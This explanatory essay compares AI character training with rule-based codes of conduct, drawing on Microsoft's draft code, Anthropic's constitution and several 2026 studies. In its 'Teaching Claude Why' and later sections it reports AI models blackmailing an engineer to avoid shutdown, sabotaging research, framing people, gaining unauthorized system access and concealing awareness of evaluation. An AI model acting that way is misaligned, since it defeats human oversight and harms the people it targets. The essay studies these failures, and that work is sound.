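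Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026 and invited the public to comment on it (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The 37-page draft should guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described it in an interview as a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control," September 2026). It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

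Suppose an AI agent preparing a factory's safety report finds that the manager has altered the accident figures. All three documents would probably lead it to refuse to file the false figures and say why, but not to write secretly to the regulator. OpenAI's reason for not contacting the regulator would be that nobody has given the agent the job of policing the factory, and Microsoft's would be that people must stay in control. Anthropic concedes that a good human professional might report the fraud, but asks Claude not to do so for now, because its judgment is not yet reliable enough and society has no arrangements for AI whistleblowers.

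Anthropic says the most about judgment, but it also restricts Claude's judgment when the stakes are high. It generally gives not undermining human oversight priority over Claude's other ethical commitments, which makes its position closer to Microsoft's than one might expect. The two companies disagree more sharply about what to tell a model about itself. Anthropic writes in the constitution that it doesn't know whether Claude's interests matter morally. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, argues that a model trained on such statements will act as if it were entitled to freedoms and may become impossible to control. He is predicting how training on one subject will affect conduct elsewhere, which is the main uncertainty about character training in general.

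### How developers train character

Character training begins once a language model has learned to predict text, and goes roughly like this:

1. **Write a document of values.** Claude's constitution is an example.
2. **Generate examples.** A model invents situations that call for those values, drafts responses, and revises them with the document in view.
3. **Fine-tune.** Developers train the model further on the revised examples, which makes it more likely to respond in a similar way. They may add essays about its values, or stories about AI characters who behave well.
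4. **Audit.** They test the model, preferably in situations unlike those in the training examples.

Developers usually combine this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training strengthens the ones that earn high scores.

### Teaching Claude Why

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training character into models at Anthropic. They wanted to correct a fault that the company had made public in 2025. In the test scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies often threatened to expose him. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people".

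Blackmailing the engineer is plainly wrong, so this is hardly a quandary in Pincoffs's sense, although Kutasov and colleagues call such scenarios ethical dilemmas. The scenario tests whether a model will do something wrong when that would serve its goal.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They then measured how often each copy misbehaved in three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

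| Training examples | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model faces similar temptations and resists | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final revision | 3 million | 19% |

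In the second and third rows, the model does the right thing in every example, but in the third it more often explains what would be wrong with the alternative. To get these explanations, the researchers told the model to be honest and to think carefully about its role, then removed the instruction before training.

The fifth row used advice to users who could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model only talked to these users, yet this training improved its conduct when it acted on its own with a company's email. In the last row, the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and most of the benefit disappeared. So the dilemmas by themselves taught the model very little, and most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice.

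The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on temptations similar to those in the three tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in the audit. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such temptations. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training a model on situations like those in a test is risky because it can hide a fault from the people testing for it.

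In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Many described how a character stayed calm or handled criticism in an ordinary difficult conversation. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. More varied training also helped, even when some of the variety came from software tools that the model had no use for.

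The evidence has limits. Most of the experiments used older or smaller models, and the audits covered a finite number of situations. The "reasoning" in the examples was the explanation a user would read, which may not be what produces a model's behaviour. Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so a model can apparently learn a good deal about Claude's character without fully adopting it.

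These results make it hard to argue that studying dilemmas is at odds with developing character. The model was taught with quandaries, which Pincoffs thought distracted philosophers from moral education. He could still point out that the right verdict alone taught the model little, and Nussbaum could add that it learned more from explicit reasons, tied to a written account of what matters, than from bare examples of good conduct. But the experiment doesn't support the kind of theory Baier rejected, because the constitution is not a system of derived principles. Advising someone else may also be unusually good practice, because an adviser has to notice what the other person has overlooked, as Appiah found with his correspondents.

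### Does the training carry over?

A December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on its released models for about a year.

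Events that summer fit this assessment. Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to poor operational security and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The testers had removed the models' safeguards against hacking, so the incidents don't show how the models would normally behave. But a stable character is desirable partly because it should still work when other safeguards are missing.

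The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to some very different situations, and Lindsey showed that developers can't count on this. How well training carries over may depend on the values chosen. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four constitutions for a small open model. Three were based on consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics respectively. The fourth, "subordinate" constitution adapted Aristotle's account of people fit only to serve, and told the model to accept human authority.

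For each constitution, Del Pinal and colleagues trained one model on 500 safety examples covering many kinds of harm, and two more on 500 examples of a single kind, either harassment or illegal acts. The narrowly trained models became safer in general, including on kinds of harm excluded from their training. Each also tended to agree with the moral statements one would expect from its constitution. But the constitutions that did best after broad training did not always do best after narrow training. The researchers conclude that developers should consider both how well a set of values performs on familiar cases and how well it carries over to new ones.

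In this experiment a moral theory works rather like a character. The consequentialist model learned from examples on topics such as harassment, without being asked to deduce verdicts from the greatest happiness principle, and then endorsed other things a consequentialist would say. But endorsing a statement is much easier than acting on it, and the test of moral outlook measured only endorsement.

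### Virtue as a pattern of rewarded behaviour

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that researchers should try to develop virtues in systems that learn from rewards. In their view, fixed rules work badly in ambiguous or changing situations, and a single reward hides conflicts between values and may be earned in ways nobody wanted. They define a virtue as a stable disposition in a system's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses each action), and they want this disposition to last when incentives or partners change. They propose letting systems learn from imperfect but decent examples and scoring values such as safety and fairness separately.

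They also discuss an existing method that gives the system a model of virtuous behaviour to stay close to. The system maximizes

E[R] − λL

where E[R] is the expected reward, L is the average squared difference between its action probabilities and those of the virtuous model, and λ determines how much that difference matters. Researchers tested the method in a game based on *Papers, Please*, in which the player is a border inspector.

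Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector earns 1 point for honesty and 3 for taking a bribe, and that the virtuous model is honest 90 per cent of the time. If the inspector is honest with probability *p*, the quantity to maximize is 3 − 2*p* − λ(*p* − 0.9)². The best value of *p* is 0.9 − 1/λ, or zero if that is negative. The inspector is therefore never honest when λ = 1, honest 40 per cent of the time when λ = 2, and honest 80 per cent of the time when λ = 10.

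But if the bribe rises from 3 points to 5, the last figure falls to 70 per cent. The method makes dishonesty less rewarding, so a large enough bribe will still produce it, whereas an honest inspector doesn't become less honest as the bribes get bigger. Ghasemi and Crowley recognize the general problem and suspect that reinforcement learning may not be able to avoid turning all moral guidance back into one number. Their proposed design therefore begins with a filter that enforces a few absolute prohibitions and leaves only the remaining decisions to a virtuous or a utilitarian policy.

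### Can a model have virtues?

Some philosophers would say that none of this is virtue. Aristotle distinguished the virtuous person from the merely self-controlled one. Two people may both return a lost wallet, though one of them badly wanted to keep it. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, uses this distinction to argue that good output does not reveal what dispositions a model has. Researchers have found representations of emotions inside Claude that affect how often it flatters users or resorts to blackmail, but Zare thinks character requires three further things:

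- **Stakes of its own.** Something must matter to the system's continued functioning. A model can ignore a sentence saying that its battery is low, but a robot can't ignore a flat battery.
- **A history.** Past events must change how the system evaluates and acts. A stored record of a favour is not yet gratitude.
- **A self-model.** The system needs a lasting organization that makes its history and values its own, and that a new prompt can't simply replace.

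The argument is most convincing for virtues like courage, which seems to require having something to lose. It is weaker for honesty, since people with severe amnesia can remain honest and kind. Zare could answer that their earlier lives formed their characters. Training also forms a model's dispositions, but Zare would deny that it gives the model a history of its own.

Developers also have a strong reason not to meet the first condition, because a system with a stake in its own survival would have its own motive for the blackmail that Anthropic was trying to eliminate. Zare accepts that such a system could be dangerous, and that the structure needed for virtue also makes vice possible. For safety, it may be enough that a model reliably behaves well, whether or not it deserves admiration.

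Zare proposes a test for this. Researchers would temporarily push a model's internal state away from its normal pattern, then see whether good conduct returns without a reminder. They would do the same to a second model that behaves equally well in ordinary tests but has learned only to recognize what evaluators reward. If both recover in the same way, the test does not distinguish them. Recovery would show only that a disposition is stable, so people would still have to judge whether it is good.

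### Checking a character

Rules have the practical advantage of being easier to check. If a company forbids its model to give instructions for making nerve gas, an inspector can look for violations, and two inspectors will usually agree. Inspectors checking whether a model has been trained to be tactful and fair need tact and fairness themselves, and may disagree. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. This matters especially to regulators, who need standards they can state in public.

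A model may also behave well because it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which it believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Rules face the same problem, since a model could obey them only when it thinks it is being watched. A rule makes a violation easier to recognize only if someone sees the violation.

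### Does AI safety treat ethics as solving dilemmas?

The term "quandary ethics" fits many of the benchmarks that present a model with a moral conflict and record its verdict, but it mostly does not fit the work of training character into AI systems. It applies only partly to the written specifications for model behavior. These set priorities for cases where instructions or values conflict, and OpenAI works through many examples in its own, but much of their content concerns everyday matters such as admitting uncertainty or not flattering users. Character training uses dilemmas mainly as teaching material, and the test of its success is how the model behaves in other situations.

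Much safety research is not about moral verdicts, and researchers can work on problems such as monitoring without taking a view on the trolley problem. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, aims to control an AI's motivations well enough to prevent it from going rogue, and begins with getting it to follow instructions when disobedience would do no serious harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists work on the blind spots of systems that monitor other models, and on confining dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that developers can switch off. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes the design of Claude's persona separately from evaluation and oversight.

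Pincoffs's complaint therefore applies to one part of the field. The larger part raises the different moral question of who should have authority over these systems and why. Ranking human control first doesn't fully answer this question, because the manager who altered the accident figures is also a human giving instructions.
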